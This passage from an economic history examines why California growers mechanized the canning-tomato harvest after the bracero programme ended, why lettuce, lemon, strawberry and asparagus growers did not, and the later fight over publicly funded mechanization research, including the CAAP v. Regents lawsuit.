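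His best evidence for the theory comes from comparing different kinds of farm work. Harvesting took about half the labour for a typical crop, cultivating a quarter and working the soil about 15 percent, so growers who wanted to save labour should have wanted harvesting machines most. For each percentage point of foreign labour, harvesting patents rose by 3.1 percent and cultivating patents by 0.9 percent, while soil-working patents fell by 0.5 percent. Only the harvesting figure is clearly different from zero. It is hard to think of another cause that would have affected the same crops in the same years, and mainly in the most labour-intensive task.

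San also checked whether the crops that used the most braceros were the ones engineers were about to tackle anyway. He repeated the analysis using only the part of each crop's exposure that came from being grown near Mexico or in counties with a large Mexican population in 1940, neither of which should affect how easy a crop is to mechanize. The effect was somewhat larger. Sixteen crops is still a small sample, and we can't tell from a patent whether anybody built the machine or whether it worked.

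Mechanizing one crop could also create a labour shortage in another, which led to the next machine. In California's Central Valley, cotton pickers used to arrive two or three weeks early to pick grapes. Once machines were picking the cotton, fewer of them came, and growers immediately began looking for a grape harvester.

Clemens and colleagues study adoption by comparing California with Ohio, where growers had no braceros to lose in 1964 and did not rush to buy harvesters. Ohio's farms, weather and canners also differed from California's, which weakens the evidence that losing braceros led growers to mechanize. The comparison does show that availability alone was not enough to make growers buy the machine.

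### Could something else explain it?

The machines may have ended the programme, since growers who no longer needed workers would have stopped lobbying for them. Something like this probably happened with cotton in Texas, as Runsten and LeVeen describe. But that is hard to reconcile with the voting records Clemens and colleagues cite, in which support collapsed in 1963 only among members of Congress from states that did not rely on braceros. The disagreement matters little for tomatoes, because California's growers fought to keep the programme to the end, and machines were picking only 3.5 percent of their crop when they lost.

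Fear of strikes is a more serious rival explanation. Farm wages began to rise after 1958 as union organizers had their first successes, and a series of strikes in 1960 and 1961 reached the tomato fields. According to the National Park Service's *A New Era of Farmworker Organizing*, strikes became more common in the years when the programme was ending. A grower who bought a harvester in 1966 may have feared a walkout in the middle of the harvest as much as a shortage of pickers. But growers had used imported workers to break strikes in the late 1940s and again in the early 1960s, and Runsten and LeVeen write that the strikes convinced growers that losing the braceros would mean more labour conflict and higher pay. Fear of strikes was therefore partly a result of the programme's ending, and one of the ways it led growers to mechanize.

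Economists have argued most about the objection that undocumented workers took the braceros' places. If they did, the labour supply never really shrank, and we can't infer from flat wages what a real shortage would do. Kaestner (2020), in *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms*, argued that data problems made it unlikely that Clemens and colleagues could have detected an effect reliably, and called their conclusion "tentative at best." Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2020), in their *Comment on Kaestner*, replied that he had not reanalysed their publicly available data, and that the large wave of illegal migration he suggested for 1965 did not happen.

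They seem to be right about 1965. Officials recorded that more than 99.5 percent of the braceros who came in 1963 and 1964 returned to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise much in the next few years, although enforcement was no weaker. Undocumented workers did come later. Border Patrol figures compiled by Philip Martin show fewer than 25,000 arrests of unauthorized farm workers a year until 1964 and almost 125,000 in 1975, when the tomato harvest had been fully mechanical for five years. Runsten and LeVeen add that California growers do not seem to have expected this migration, so they made their decisions in the mid-1960s believing they had lost their supply of cheap workers.

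Kaestner's worry about the data is better founded. Clemens and colleagues used the government's count of all hired farm workers to check whether undocumented workers had replaced the braceros, but that count is missing for 11 of the 46 states. One of their two wage series has no figures for California in most years after 1964, and the other stops in 1971. Their result is good evidence about the first six or seven years but weak evidence about the rest of the 1970s.

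### What kind of shortage was it?

Runsten and LeVeen accept that the tomato harvester looks like a textbook case of induced innovation, but they object to the word "scarcity." California had plenty of people who did casual farm work. In their view, growers were short of people who would do hard work in poor conditions for very low pay, whom the government had previously supplied. The wage that growers compared with the price of a machine resulted from a long conflict with workers in which the state had mostly taken the growers' side.

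An economist could reply that labour is always scarce at some wage, and that a theory of what growers do when labour becomes expensive doesn't need to explain why it was cheap before. That seems right for predicting whether growers would buy machines, because more expensive labour made the harvester a better buy, whatever had raised the cost.

Their point matters more for the years before 1964. If policy kept pickers' wages low, it also delayed the machine, and growers might have wanted a harvester ten years sooner without the braceros.

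### Restricting labour as a way to raise wages

The people who ended the programme wanted to raise American farmworkers' pay, but the evidence up to 1971 suggests that ending it did not do so. Clemens and colleagues conclude that the policy failed. Growers who could buy machines bought them, and many of the others grew less.

The growers lost as well. San followed the value of farmland in each county from 1950 to 1982, since the price of land reflects the profit buyers expect from it. In the states that had used braceros, land values fell permanently, relative to other counties, where crops had depended most on foreign workers. This fits Runsten and LeVeen's argument that buyers had built the profit from cheap labour into the price of land. New machines made up for only part of the loss. San did not try to measure what consumers or machinery makers gained.

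Ending the bracero program may have helped farmworkers later, through the unions. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, notes that contracts won by the United Farm Workers and the Teamsters often raised wages by 30 to 50 percent and gave farmworkers health insurance and pensions for the first time. These contracts would have been harder to win while growers could bring in braceros to break a strike. But the gains went to workers with union contracts, which took years of organizing to win.

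The same argument continues over H-2A, the visa programme that now brings seasonal workers to American farms. The Federalist's *Trump Needs To End Big Agriculture's Cheap Foreign Labor Racket* (2026) attacks a new rule that cuts the required wage for these workers by as much as $5 to $7 an hour in some states, and argues that cheap guest labour holds back both modernization and American wages. The bracero evidence supports the first claim much better than the second, because if growers respond to a shortage by buying machines, they no longer need to raise pay to compete for workers.

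Valencia (2025), in *Visa Regulations, Agricultural Employment, and Productivity*, compared neighbouring counties across state lines where the required H-2A wage differed. When that wage was 1 percent higher, employment and total payrolls were unchanged, but the value of farm machinery was 1.2 percent higher because farms had more valuable machines rather than more of them. Some of his other estimates, such as a 4.6 percent rise in crop sales, are hard to believe as effects of wages alone. The government also sets the required wage from what farms in the region paid the year before, so prosperous regions may have had both higher wages and newer machines.

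Farmers still raise pay when they are short of workers. Maredia (2025) found that California farmers with a labour shortage were 21 percentage points more likely to raise wages, and that raising wages was a more common response than adopting labour-saving technology. Tomato growers also raised wages in 1965, before most of them had a machine. A farm can fill its vacancies by outbidding its neighbours, but this moves workers between farms without raising the average wage for long.

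Setting a minimum wage for guest workers may do more for Americans' pay than sending them home. Valencia cites a 2024 study by Rutledge and colleagues, who found that raising the required wage for H-2A guest workers also raised the pay of domestic workers, including on farms that employed no guest workers.

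## Why did other crops that lost the same workers not mechanize?

Lemon, lettuce and strawberry growers, like tomato growers, lost most of their pickers at the end of 1964. Braceros had made up about 70 percent of the peak workforce in those three crops, but growers kept harvesting by hand and still did well. Runsten and LeVeen compile figures for 26 California crops, in which output rose 49 percent between 1963 and 1976 while hours of hand labour fell 15 percent. Machines account for some of that saving in labour, but in lemons and lettuce it came from labour rationalization, which means reorganizing hand work so that fewer, steadier and better-paid people do it.

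### A lettuce harvester that nobody bought

Growers sell iceberg lettuce only fresh, and the heads in a field don't mature together. When the University of California began work on a harvester in 1962, its researchers decided they could not breed a lettuce that ripened evenly, although Hanna had bred such a tomato. They needed a machine that could test each head for maturity and leave the immature ones standing. Engineers built one within two years, and a licensed test model was in the field by late 1964, just as the braceros were leaving. It used a pressure sensor, which growers disliked. The engineers then tried gamma rays to measure each head's density, and federal researchers later tried X-rays.

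Growers still had not adopted the lettuce harvester by 1981. Its sensor was expensive and likely to need constant repair. A 1965 study also found that the machine cost more in labour than cutting by hand, largely because it couldn't trim the lettuce. Hand cutters trim each head as they cut it, but a grower using the machine would have had to pay someone to handle the heads again to trim them.

Lettuce growers could also keep the men they already had. Under Public Law 414, an immigration law of the early 1950s, a Mexican could settle in the United States with a green card if an American employer offered him a job in writing, and the law set no limit on the number from Mexico. Growers probably sponsored the braceros who had proved reliable. By 1966 they had apparently replaced all their contract crews with immigrant ones, although nobody knows how many undocumented men also worked in those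 crews.

Unlike a bracero, a man with a green card could take any job, so growers had to pay him enough to stay. Lettuce growers could afford this because they needed only about 6,000 harvest workers, compared with 40,000 for tomatoes, and because the work was skilled and lasted almost all year. A few large firms ran the industry and moved their crews with the harvest, from Arizona and the Imperial Valley north to Salinas. By 1976 a given quantity of lettuce took 56 percent less labour than in 1963.

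This made growers dependent on a settled group of skilled workers, who were among the first in California agriculture to unionize. After strikes and boycotts, the growers paid for more research on the harvester. Runsten and LeVeen write that workers who wanted higher pay then had to consider that growers might switch to the machine, even though nobody was using it.

### Fewer lemon pickers, working longer

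Lemon growers could not use machines either. The tree shakers that the university tested produced three to seven times as much unmarketable fruit as hand picking.

The growers had begun managing pickers early, however. After wartime strikes, the university had designed a piece rate for Ventura County that varied with tree height and crop size, so that an efficient picker could earn a similar hourly wage in a poor orchard and a good one. Growers introduced it in 1944, and pickers worked about 40 percent faster. The growers therefore needed 29 percent fewer pickers, and total labour costs did not rise.

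When the braceros left, the lemon growers' associations that ran the harvest crews sponsored green-card workers and began offering a guaranteed minimum wage, paid vacations and health insurance. They gave new pickers two months to become fast enough to earn more than the minimum and did not rehire those who failed. They also lengthened the season. Ripe lemons keep on the tree, so an association that plans well can spread the picking over much of the year. It can also train pickers to prune when there is nothing to harvest.

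One association of 300 growers recorded the results. The last column divides the boxes it picked by the hours it paid for:

| Year | Pickers | Days worked per picker | Total hours | Boxes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 8,517 | 17 | 1,286,000 | 3.4 |
| 1966 | 6,611 | 31 | 1,833,000 | 3.9 |
| 1967 | 5,188 | 40 | 1,849,000 | 4.7 |
| 1969 | 3,585 | 42 | 1,342,000 | 4.9 |
| 1972 | 3,335 | 55 | 1,599,000 | 4.3 |

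The association employed 61 percent fewer pickers in 1972 than in 1965, yet it paid for 24 percent more hours. Pickers got faster until about 1967 and then hardly improved. Their number kept falling mainly because each picker worked more days. The lemon pickers who stayed had much better jobs than before, but several thousand others lost even the 17 days' work they used to have.

Runsten and LeVeen report that wages rose by more than 50 percent between 1966 and 1972, while the cost of picking a box rose by less than 20 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile, because boxes picked per hour rose only 11 percent over those years and the raise should therefore have added about a third to the labour cost of a box. Growers may have saved some of the difference by recruiting and supervising half as many people.

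### Strawberries return to sharecropping

In the early 1960s strawberries looked like the crop California was most likely to lose. The fruit bruises easily, and each plant bears fruit over a long season and for more than one year, so growers could not use a machine that destroyed the plants. Picking made up well over half of their costs. Imports from Mexico had helped cut California's processing crop by half between 1956 and 1959, and the Mexican freezing plants that supplied them paid workers $1.56 a day in 1965, about a tenth of the American wage. A University of California report in 1963 predicted that the large growers would probably give up.

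Instead, production rose from 229 million pounds in 1964 to 526 million in 1978. Growers gave the university about $48,500 a year for research on yields, which rose from under 13 tons an acre to about 20. The higher yields saved little labour, since hours of hand work rose almost as fast as output, but they spread the other costs of an acre over more fruit.

Growers also changed how they paid. One group paid braceros $1.00 an hour in 1964. In 1965 it offered $1.25 and then $1.40, with the option of a piece rate that soon earned pickers over $2.00 an hour. Employment fell 41 percent that year while the harvest fell only 22 percent, so each worker picked about a third more fruit. Small growers in the north sponsored braceros they knew, rehired the same people every year and planted other crops to lengthen the season.

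Many of the largest growers went back to sharecropping, which had been normal in strawberries until the Second World War, when the government interned the Japanese families who did it. The new sharecroppers were mostly Mexican-American former farmworkers, each with three to five acres. The landowner supplied nearly everything except the boxes and the field labour, and split the receipts equally with the sharecropper. Yields were now so high that a family could no longer pick its plot without hired help. In two cases that one researcher studied, the hired pickers were mainly inexperienced people from Oaxaca, all in the country illegally.

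Sharecropping gave landowners very cheap labour without making them employers. It also protected them from the United Farm Workers, because the union regarded sharecroppers as farmers. Growers who did not want to pay for a permanent crew could use sharecropping as an alternative to labour rationalization.

### Canners buy their white asparagus abroad

White asparagus grows under mounded soil, and workers had to cut each spear eight to ten inches below the surface. They went through the field every day of the season. American growers produced it only in the San Joaquin Delta, entirely for canning and largely for export. While braceros did the work, growers paid less per pound for cutting white asparagus than green, although the white was harder to cut. The recommended rate for white rose from $4.10 per hundred pounds in 1964 to $6.15 in 1966.

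A San Jose firm had built a harvester for white asparagus in 1951, but braceros made it unnecessary. The university revived it in 1964 and tested it for two years. Runsten and LeVeen judge that the prototype worked about as well as the early tomato harvesters. By then, canners in Taiwan had begun exporting white asparagus to Europe. The United States supplied 76 percent of West Germany's canned asparagus imports in 1964 and less than 1 percent in 1971, when Taiwan supplied 95 percent. California's canned white crop fell 81 percent from 1964 to 1967, so growers had little reason to buy the machine even if it could have been perfected. Del Monte later moved its production to Mexico.

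Runsten and LeVeen think California might have mechanized the crop if Taiwan had not entered the market. We can't assume so, because harvest labour was only part of the problem. A field machine would not have reduced the work in the cannery, where workers had to peel, trim and sort the spears. A can of asparagus took about four times as much labour to process as a can of tomatoes.

### Sugar beets and cotton

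Sugar-beet growers had mechanized their harvest during the war, but they still used braceros in spring to thin the seedlings. Thinning machines reduced the yield too much to be worthwhile. Growers had more hope of avoiding thinning altogether by precisely planting a seed, perfected in 1956, that produced a single plant. They cut their use of braceros from 4,560 in 1958 to 2,670 in 1963, and they replaced the remaining braceros without much trouble because few other crops needed workers in spring.

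Growers then stopped short of fully mechanizing thinning and hoeing. As more undocumented workers arrived, growers had less reason to buy new equipment or herbicides. In 1976 workers still did 40 percent of the thinning and 90 percent of the hoeing by hand, even though the same farmers harvested the same fields entirely by machine. This is probably the clearest evidence that cheap labour at the right time of year can hold back mechanization.

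Most cotton growers had machines by 1964. Thousands of farmers across the country grew cotton or sugar beets, so a machinery company could expect to sell many harvesters for those crops, while it could sell a lettuce harvester in only a few valleys. Private firms could also develop the cotton picker largely by themselves because it did not depend on a new kind of plant.

### What decided the outcome

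| Crop | Ripens together? | Buyers | Braceros at 1963 peak, and season | Growers' organization | Other labour or supply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canning tomatoes | Yes, after breeding | Canners, who accepted some damage | 38,100; July to November | Loose | Too many workers to sponsor | Machine |
| Lettuce | No | Fresh market | 6,140; nearly all year | A few large firms | Green-card workers | Steady hand crews |
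| Lemons | No | Rejected shaken fruit | 3,530; much of the year | Strong associations | Green-card workers | Steady hand crews |
| Strawberries | No | Mostly fresh market | 10,500; long season | Joint research, separate hiring | Sharecroppers and their hired help | Hand picking, higher yields |
| White asparagus | No | Canners | 4,890, including green; daily cutting | Joint research | Taiwan, then Mexico | Production moved abroad |
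| Sugar beets (harvest) | Yes | Refiners, who accepted rough topping | None; autumn | Led by refiners | Wartime shortage | Machine by 1945 |

There are too few crops, with too many differences between them, to say how much each factor mattered, but some comparisons come close to isolating one. Runsten and LeVeen's figures separate tomatoes and peaches grown for processing from those sold fresh. Between 1963 and 1976, labour per ton fell 79 percent in canning tomatoes and about 21 percent in fresh ones, going by total hours and output for the latter. It fell 46 percent in canning peaches and hardly at all in fresh peaches. The fruit is much the same in each pair, so buyers' tolerance of damage seems to have made a large difference.

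White asparagus did not mechanize even though canners bought the whole crop. Engineers did build a harvester for lettuce, which matured unevenly, that could pick only the heads that were ready. But having to select heads made the machine more complicated and expensive, and growers compared it with whatever labour they could get.

The labour growers could get depended on how many workers they needed and how they were organized. Tomato growers needed so many people for so few months that sponsoring them all made little sense. They had hired braceros through contractors or temporary associations, and many did not plant tomatoes every year, so unlike lemon growers they had no permanent organization that could recruit workers and keep them busy. If tomatoes had needed 5,000 pickers for most of the year, growers might well have kept them on and bought the harvester much later.

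Growers sometimes avoided a machine because of its effect on other crops. In Santa Clara County, some opposed mechanizing the prune harvest in the early 1960s because they feared that pickers would no longer come to the area for the apricots. Their opposition delayed mechanization at most, as labour per ton of prunes fell 83 percent statewide by 1976.

### Which harvests people still do by hand

Philip Martin, in a report for the Center for Immigration Studies (2024), says that crops are generally easier to harvest by machine if they can be picked in one pass rather than selectively, and if they are sold for processing rather than fresh. Both rules fit the crops of the 1960s. In 2024 people still picked most of the apples, strawberries, iceberg lettuce, melons, table grapes and fresh tomatoes, while machines harvested 90 percent of California's wine grapes. *Trump’s farmworker pay cut moved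 $2.5 billion a year* (Wallace, 2026) still lists melons, apples and tomatoes among the crops that machines can't easily pick. Farms also had approval to fill a record 398,258 seasonal jobs with foreign workers on H-2A visas in fiscal 2025, so they had not found machines for most of this work.

Blueberry growers who sell to the fresh market can lose money by switching from hand picking to machines. By Martin's figures, picking a pound costs about 50 cents by hand and 20 cents or less by machine, but a grower gets about $2 for a pound of fresh berries and under $1 for a pound to freeze. The machine saves about 30 cents on every pound but costs the grower over a dollar on each pound it makes unfit to sell fresh. Switching to the machine loses money once that happens to about three pounds in ten.

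Raisin growers have had a good method for harvesting by machine since the 1960s, but most have not used it. They traditionally cut the grapes by hand and dry them on trays on the ground, which takes about 19 hours of labour per ton of raisins. Drying the grapes on the vine and harvesting them by machine takes about four and a half. *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* (Charlton, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) puts the cost of switching at $13,994 an acre, for new vines, trellises and equipment. An acre yields about four tons this way, so the method saves about 59 hours of labour per acre each year. At $15 an hour, the labour savings alone would take about sixteen years to repay the cost. The method pays at 2016 wages only because it also doubles the yield. Many raisin growers are over 60 and own small vineyards, and in 2017 only about 9 percent of the acreage used the method.

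By 2019, robots had made more progress with weeding and thinning than with picking. In field tests that Charlton and colleagues cite, automated lettuce thinners cut the work from 7.3 hours an acre to 2.0, and a robotic cultivator reduced hand-weeding time by 20 to 45 percent. An apple-picking robot picked one apple a second, while a worker on a platform picked about one every second and a half. But the figure for the robot's speed came from its developers, who had pruned the trees to about 25 centimetres wide and thinned the apples so that each hung alone. Growers who want such a robot may have to replant their orchards, much as tomato growers had to change their fields.

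Selective apple harvesters were still in development in 2024, and Martin expected people to pick most strawberries for another decade. He may be too cautious, since the cameras and software have had time to improve, but forecasts in this field have usually predicted mechanization too early. Around 1970, a study for the Department of Labor concluded that within ten years farms would no longer need seasonal workers.

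Hand picking has also become more efficient. Apple growers replace ladders with platforms, and some strawberry growers run a conveyor belt in front of the pickers so they walk less. Like the lemon growers' better picking bags, these aids cost less than a full harvester and make it harder for one to compete with hand picking.

### Immigration enforcement and the guest-worker wage

Federal policy since 2025 has made unauthorized farmworkers harder to hire and guest workers cheaper. According to Martin, about half of the workers on American crop farms have been unauthorized since the mid-1990s. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Adverse Effect Wage Rate Methodology for the Temporary Employment of H-2A Nonimmigrants* (2025), the rule that lowered guest workers' pay, said that illegal crossings were down 93 percent from their recent peak and that farms faced a "structural, not cyclical, workforce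 crisis." The department had a reason to stress the shortage, because it was using the emergency to justify skipping the usual public comment. If the department is right about the shortage, growers have more reason to buy machines, as they did in 1965.

The rule itself lowers the minimum H-2A wage. For most farm jobs, that minimum used to be the average farmworker's wage in the state or region. According to the Congressional Research Service's *New Adverse Effect Wage Rate Methodology for Temporary Employment of H-2A Nonimmigrants* (2026), the Labor Department now bases the entry-level rate on the average pay of the lowest-paid third of workers, then deducts an allowance for the housing that employers have to provide. The department expected 92 percent of jobs to get the entry-level rate. In California the minimum dropped 15 percent, from $19.97 an hour to $16.90, and would have dropped further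 without the state's own minimum wage. Wallace reports that the department estimates the change moves $2.46 billion a year from workers to employers.

A federal judge ruled on 26 August 2026 that the department had acted unlawfully, partly because it had not properly considered whether such low rates would protect American workers. He left the rule in force because the programme would otherwise have had no wage rates, and the department has until 30 December to replace it. Growers may then owe back pay.

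These policies partly offset each other for a grower deciding whether to mechanize. A grower who loses undocumented pickers can replace them with guest workers at a lower wage than before, much as lettuce growers replaced braceros with green-card holders. But he can't be sure how long that wage will last, and a new orchard or vineyard takes many years to pay for itself.

Growers may also give up the crop, as they did with white asparagus. The United States imports about 60 percent of its fresh fruit and 35 percent of its fresh vegetables, much of it from Mexico. Martin thinks imports are doing more than machines to reduce the number of American farmworkers.

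## Who paid for the research, and could the public steer it?

The University of California developed the tomato harvester, the lettuce harvester that nobody bought and the lemon pickers' piece rate. Taxpayers paid for most of its research on harvesting machines. By the late 1970s farmworkers and small farmers were asking why the public should pay to develop machines that eliminated jobs, and they tried to change the university's research through the legislature, the federal government and the courts.

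### Why companies left the work to the university

Companies could not expect to earn much from tomato harvesters. By 1969 about 1,500 machines were picking California's whole canning crop, according to Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* (1978), an essay by two activist groups, one of which later sued the university. At the essay's price of $25,000 per machine, sales in the 1960s totaled less than $40 million, and at least five makes were competing for them. After that, manufacturers could sell mainly replacements.

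An engineering firm that built a harvester in 1950 would also have had no suitable tomato for it to pick, and a seed company that bred Hanna's tomato would have had no customers until somebody built the machine. Runsten and LeVeen conclude that mechanizing such a crop was slow and expensive and required someone to coordinate many separate lines of research. The university already employed the breeders, engineers and food scientists, and could keep paying them through ten years of failed prototypes.

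The government also set up stations that took random samples from the loads growers sent to canneries, which settled a dispute that could have slowed the change to machines. Philip Martin points out in his 2024 report for the Center for Immigration Studies that a grower might not argue if a cannery rejected a 50-pound box worth $2 at recent prices, but would certainly argue over a truckload worth $1,000.

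### Where the money came from

Apart from small grants from growers, such as the $1,000 in 1956, the university bore most of the cost of Hanna's project until the crash programme of 1959. Better figures exist for the 1970s. In The Nation's *The Farm Workers' Next Battle*, the United Farm Workers gave a breakdown of the university's spending on mechanization research in 1975–76. The sums below apply those shares to the $1.8 million a year that Science for the People reports for 29 projects soon afterwards:

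| Source | Share | Approximate sum per year |
|---|---|---|
| State general fund | 69.5% | $1,250,000 |
| Marketing orders | 17.6% | $317,000 |
| Gifts from industry | 6.5% | $117,000 |
| Federal government | 6.4% | $115,000 |

The critics counted everything except the gifts as public money, about 93 percent of the total. That is misleading because it includes money from marketing orders. Under a California law, the growers or processors of a crop could vote for a marketing order, which taxed all the crop's producers, and a board they chose spent the proceeds on advertising, market surveys or research. The state enforced the tax, but the industry paid it and decided how to use it. If marketing orders are counted as industry money, growers and processors paid about a quarter of the total and taxpayers paid the rest.

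The critics' more serious charge was that the industry, by providing a quarter of the money, controlled how the rest was spent. The university paid its professors and gave them laboratories but provided little for research staff and supplies, so they had to raise that money outside. Isao Fujimoto, who studied the system at Davis, found that the outside funders most influenced what researchers worked on. Science for the People said that one donated dollar determined how the university used four.

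The histories of three crops support a weaker version of this charge. In sugar beets, the state experiment station and the federal Department of Agriculture began studying mechanization in 1931, and the beet-sugar industry added grants after 1938. Hanna had been breeding his tomato for years before the growers gave him substantial support. The university began working on lettuce mechanization in 1962, and lettuce growers contributed $13,500 for a mechanical picker when 8,000 workers in the Salinas Valley went on strike in 1970. In all three crops, public researchers had already begun the work, and the industry paid to speed it up when it was worried about labour.

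Outside funding probably had more effect on which subjects went unstudied. William Friedland, a sociologist at the university's Santa Cruz campus, wanted to study how the lettuce harvester would affect farmworkers, but the administration would not pay for the study and growers' groups had no reason to. In 1977 James Kendrick, the university's vice-president for agriculture, admitted to a legislative committee that none of the university's 1,500 agricultural scientists was analysing the impact of its research.

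### The union's appeal to the regents

National critics had made similar complaints a few years earlier. In 1972 the Agribusiness Accountability Project, an advocacy group in Washington, attacked the whole land-grant system, the public universities that the government had endowed with land and their farm-research stations. The group estimated that the system cost taxpayers $750 million a year and argued that the money no longer served rural people or consumers.

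In California the critics went first to the legislature. In April 1977 a spokesman for the United Farm Workers asked an Assembly committee to suspend research that displaced labour until somebody had studied its social effects and the state had arranged to compensate the workers. The Assembly added a rider to the university's budget requiring "social impact reports" on such research. University officials objected that the rider would limit researchers' "freedom of inquiry" and lobbied hard against it, and the legislature removed it. A separate bill would have required impact studies before the state funded mechanization research. It died in committee, as did a bill to tax those who profited from the machines and use the money to help displaced workers.

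On 16 February 1978 the union took its case to the regents, the university's governing board. It said it did not oppose mechanization and congratulated the university on its technology. But it called the technology half of the job, and said the other half was to develop programmes for the workers who were losing their jobs. The union also asked the regents to join it in urging Governor Brown to appoint an independent committee on the effects of the research.

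Kendrick replied that the university was an agent of change and "does not decide public policy or compensate losers among conflicting societal interests." This is partly fair, since a plant breeder has no authority to set up a welfare programme. But the university had just lobbied to keep the legislature from setting policy on its research, so it is hard to accept that it was leaving such decisions to others. It had also involved itself in the conflict between growers and workers. The Nation describes a university pamphlet, published in 1976, the year after farmworkers won the right to organize, that answered growers' questions about stopping a union, including whether to "just mechanize and forget labor problems."

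### What Bergland cut

The critics had more success with the federal government. Bob Bergland, President Carter's Secretary of Agriculture, announced that he would not put federal money into "any project that reduces the need for farm labor." Fruit Growers News' *Let's Mechanize Our Way to a Better Future* (2008) dates the announcement to 1978, but a 2000 paper for the Center for Immigration Studies by the agricultural researchers Sarig, Thompson and Brown dates it to 1979. The later date fits better with the account of Runsten and LeVeen, who wrote in early 1981 that Bergland had acted after the 1979 lawsuit and had abruptly cancelled all federal funds for labour-saving research in California.

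None of these accounts gives a sum, but it cannot have been large in California, where the federal government had contributed only about $115,000 a year to mechanization research. Runsten and LeVeen thought the greater danger to the research was that the state might withdraw its own, much larger contribution for the same reason.

The decision seems to have done more damage outside California. Fruit Growers News, a trade paper that wanted more mechanization, says engineers at universities and in the department's Agricultural Research Service lost their funding. Superiors ordered some of them to chop up their machines for scrap, and a few took their projects to private developers instead. Other projects survived, including Don Peterson's fruit machines, which were reaching growers in 2008, two years after he retired.

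The 2000 paper describes a slower decline, in which Bergland's policy "gradually ended" public funding until the department had only one poorly funded project on mechanical harvesting. Bergland left office in January 1981, so it is hard to hold him responsible for twenty years of decline. His successors could have restored the money, and by the time the lawsuit reached the appeals court, federal lawyers were supporting the university.

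Bergland's department took a more careful position in *A Time to Choose* (1981), a report on the structure of American farming. The report calls technological change "almost never neutral," because it helps people who can adapt and puts others at a disadvantage. It suggests that large farms were more efficient partly because public researchers had focused on large-scale equipment, and that research on machinery for smaller farms might have helped more of them compete. This was an argument for developing different machines, whereas Bergland's announcement ruled out any that saved labour.

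### The case against the university

The California Agrarian Action Project, which had co-written the Science for the People essay, sued the university in 1979 together with 19 farmworkers. Their lawyers wanted a judge to halt publicly funded mechanization research until an outside body could review it. They defined mechanization broadly enough to cover herbicides, new crop varieties and better ways of handling produce. Martin (1985), in *Western Farm Labor Issues*, lists five charges about the effects of the research and summarizes a rebuttal that he and Alan Olmstead had published earlier that year. The table sets their replies beside evidence that the plaintiffs used in court or in their essay:

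| Charge | Plaintiffs' evidence | Martin and Olmstead's reply |
|---|---|---|
| It displaced farmworkers | The harvester eliminated 32,000 picking jobs | Over 85% of the 1963 workforce were braceros, and more Americans worked in the harvest in the 1980s |
| It drove out small farms | 85% of 4,000 canning-tomato growers left within ten years | Tomato farms fell 36% from 1959 to 1978, but 63% from 1945 to 1964 |
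| It raised prices | Canned tomatoes rose 111% after 1964, processed fruit and vegetables 76% | Demand grew as Americans ate more pizza and pasta |
| It harmed rural towns | In a 1940s study, a town among small farms had more equal incomes than one among large farms | The two towns had different water, soil and transport |
| It weakened unions | Growers paid for research during strikes | Illegal immigration did unions more harm |

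Martin taught at Davis, so he was defending his own university, but several of these replies are convincing. The rise in tomato prices, for example, doesn't show what prices would have been without the machine. The two sides evidently counted different groups of farms when they gave farm numbers.

The reply on jobs is weaker than it looks. Martin puts the number of harvest workers at 44,000 in 1963 and about 8,000 in 1983. If over 85 percent of the 1963 workers were braceros, fewer than 6,600 were Americans, so the number of Americans rose by perhaps 1,500 or more over twenty years. But this comparison leaves out the years between, when growers hired thousands of sorters and then replaced many of them with electronic sorters. The union counted 27,000 workers in the 1976 harvest. John Powers, a Davis professor, was the first to apply this kind of colour sorting to farm machinery, so the plaintiffs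 could have made a stronger case about jobs by focusing on the electronic sorter instead of the harvester.

The dean of agriculture at Davis had told a reporter that fear of strikes drove growers to mechanize. This gave the plaintiffs good evidence of growers' motives, but not of how much the machines weakened the unions. Martin attributed the unions' troubles mainly to the arrival of illegal immigrants, who also made machines less necessary.

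No court decided who was right. Rulings in 1985 removed all five charges from the trial. The plaintiffs also lost or dropped their claims that some regents had interests in firms that benefited from the research and that using public funds to help private producers was an illegal gift. That left a question about the Hatch Act of 1887, which provides federal money for state agricultural experiment stations.

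### A victory at trial, reversed on appeal

The plaintiffs won on that question in 1987. Judge Raymond Marsh held that the Hatch Act required the university to give "primary consideration" to small family farmers when it spent federal research money, and that it had failed to do so. The Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research* reports that he gave the university 90 days to produce a plan for revising its $116-million-a-year programme and told it to be ready to report to him annually for five years.

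The ruling mattered because federal money was spread across many projects. The university received about $4 million a year, which supported 528 of its 1,327 projects at an average of about $7,600 each. A court could therefore influence 40 percent of the projects by setting conditions on 3 percent of the budget. The plaintiffs had accused growers of using much the same kind of leverage, and they had it themselves only because the research was public. They could not have brought this suit against a private firm such as Blackwelder, and companies now pay for most AI development.

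University lawyers warned that the order threatened academic freedom and would politicize research. William Hoerger, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, thought it would shift research away from expensive technology towards the help with management, finance and marketing that small farmers needed. The order offered farmworkers less, because they were only one of the groups the university would have to consider, and small farmers had priority.

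The Court of Appeal reversed the judgment on 25 May 1989. In *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California*, Presiding Justice Low (1989) began with the text of the Hatch Act. The Act lists broad aims, including efficient production, a prosperous rural life and the welfare of consumers, but neither the Act nor its legislative history contains the term "small family farmer." The Act also contains no procedure for checking who benefits from research.

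Under the Supreme Court's rule at the time, when a law did not address a question, a court had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency in charge, in this case the Department of Agriculture. Under the department's manual, the experiment stations were responsible for choosing projects and had to review their scientific merit, but did not have to assess the effects on particular groups. The department had approved the university's procedures and reviewed every project that used Hatch Act money.

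The plaintiffs cited a 1977 law in which Congress declared that no farm programme should put family farms at an unfair economic disadvantage. Low replied that the law required only an annual report from the Secretary of Agriculture. Congress had also funded research for small farms through a separate law, which suggested to him that it had not meant to narrow the Hatch Act. He added that a court was not the place to debate national farm policy.

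Low also noted that federal money made up 3 percent of the experiment station's budget and that the trial court had never found that Hatch Act research injured anyone. The decision didn't depend on either fact. Even if the plaintiffs had proved that the harvester ruined small farmers, the Act would not have required a review of research for such effects. Congress or the state legislature could have required one, but the legislature had already declined to in 1977.

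### What the campaign achieved

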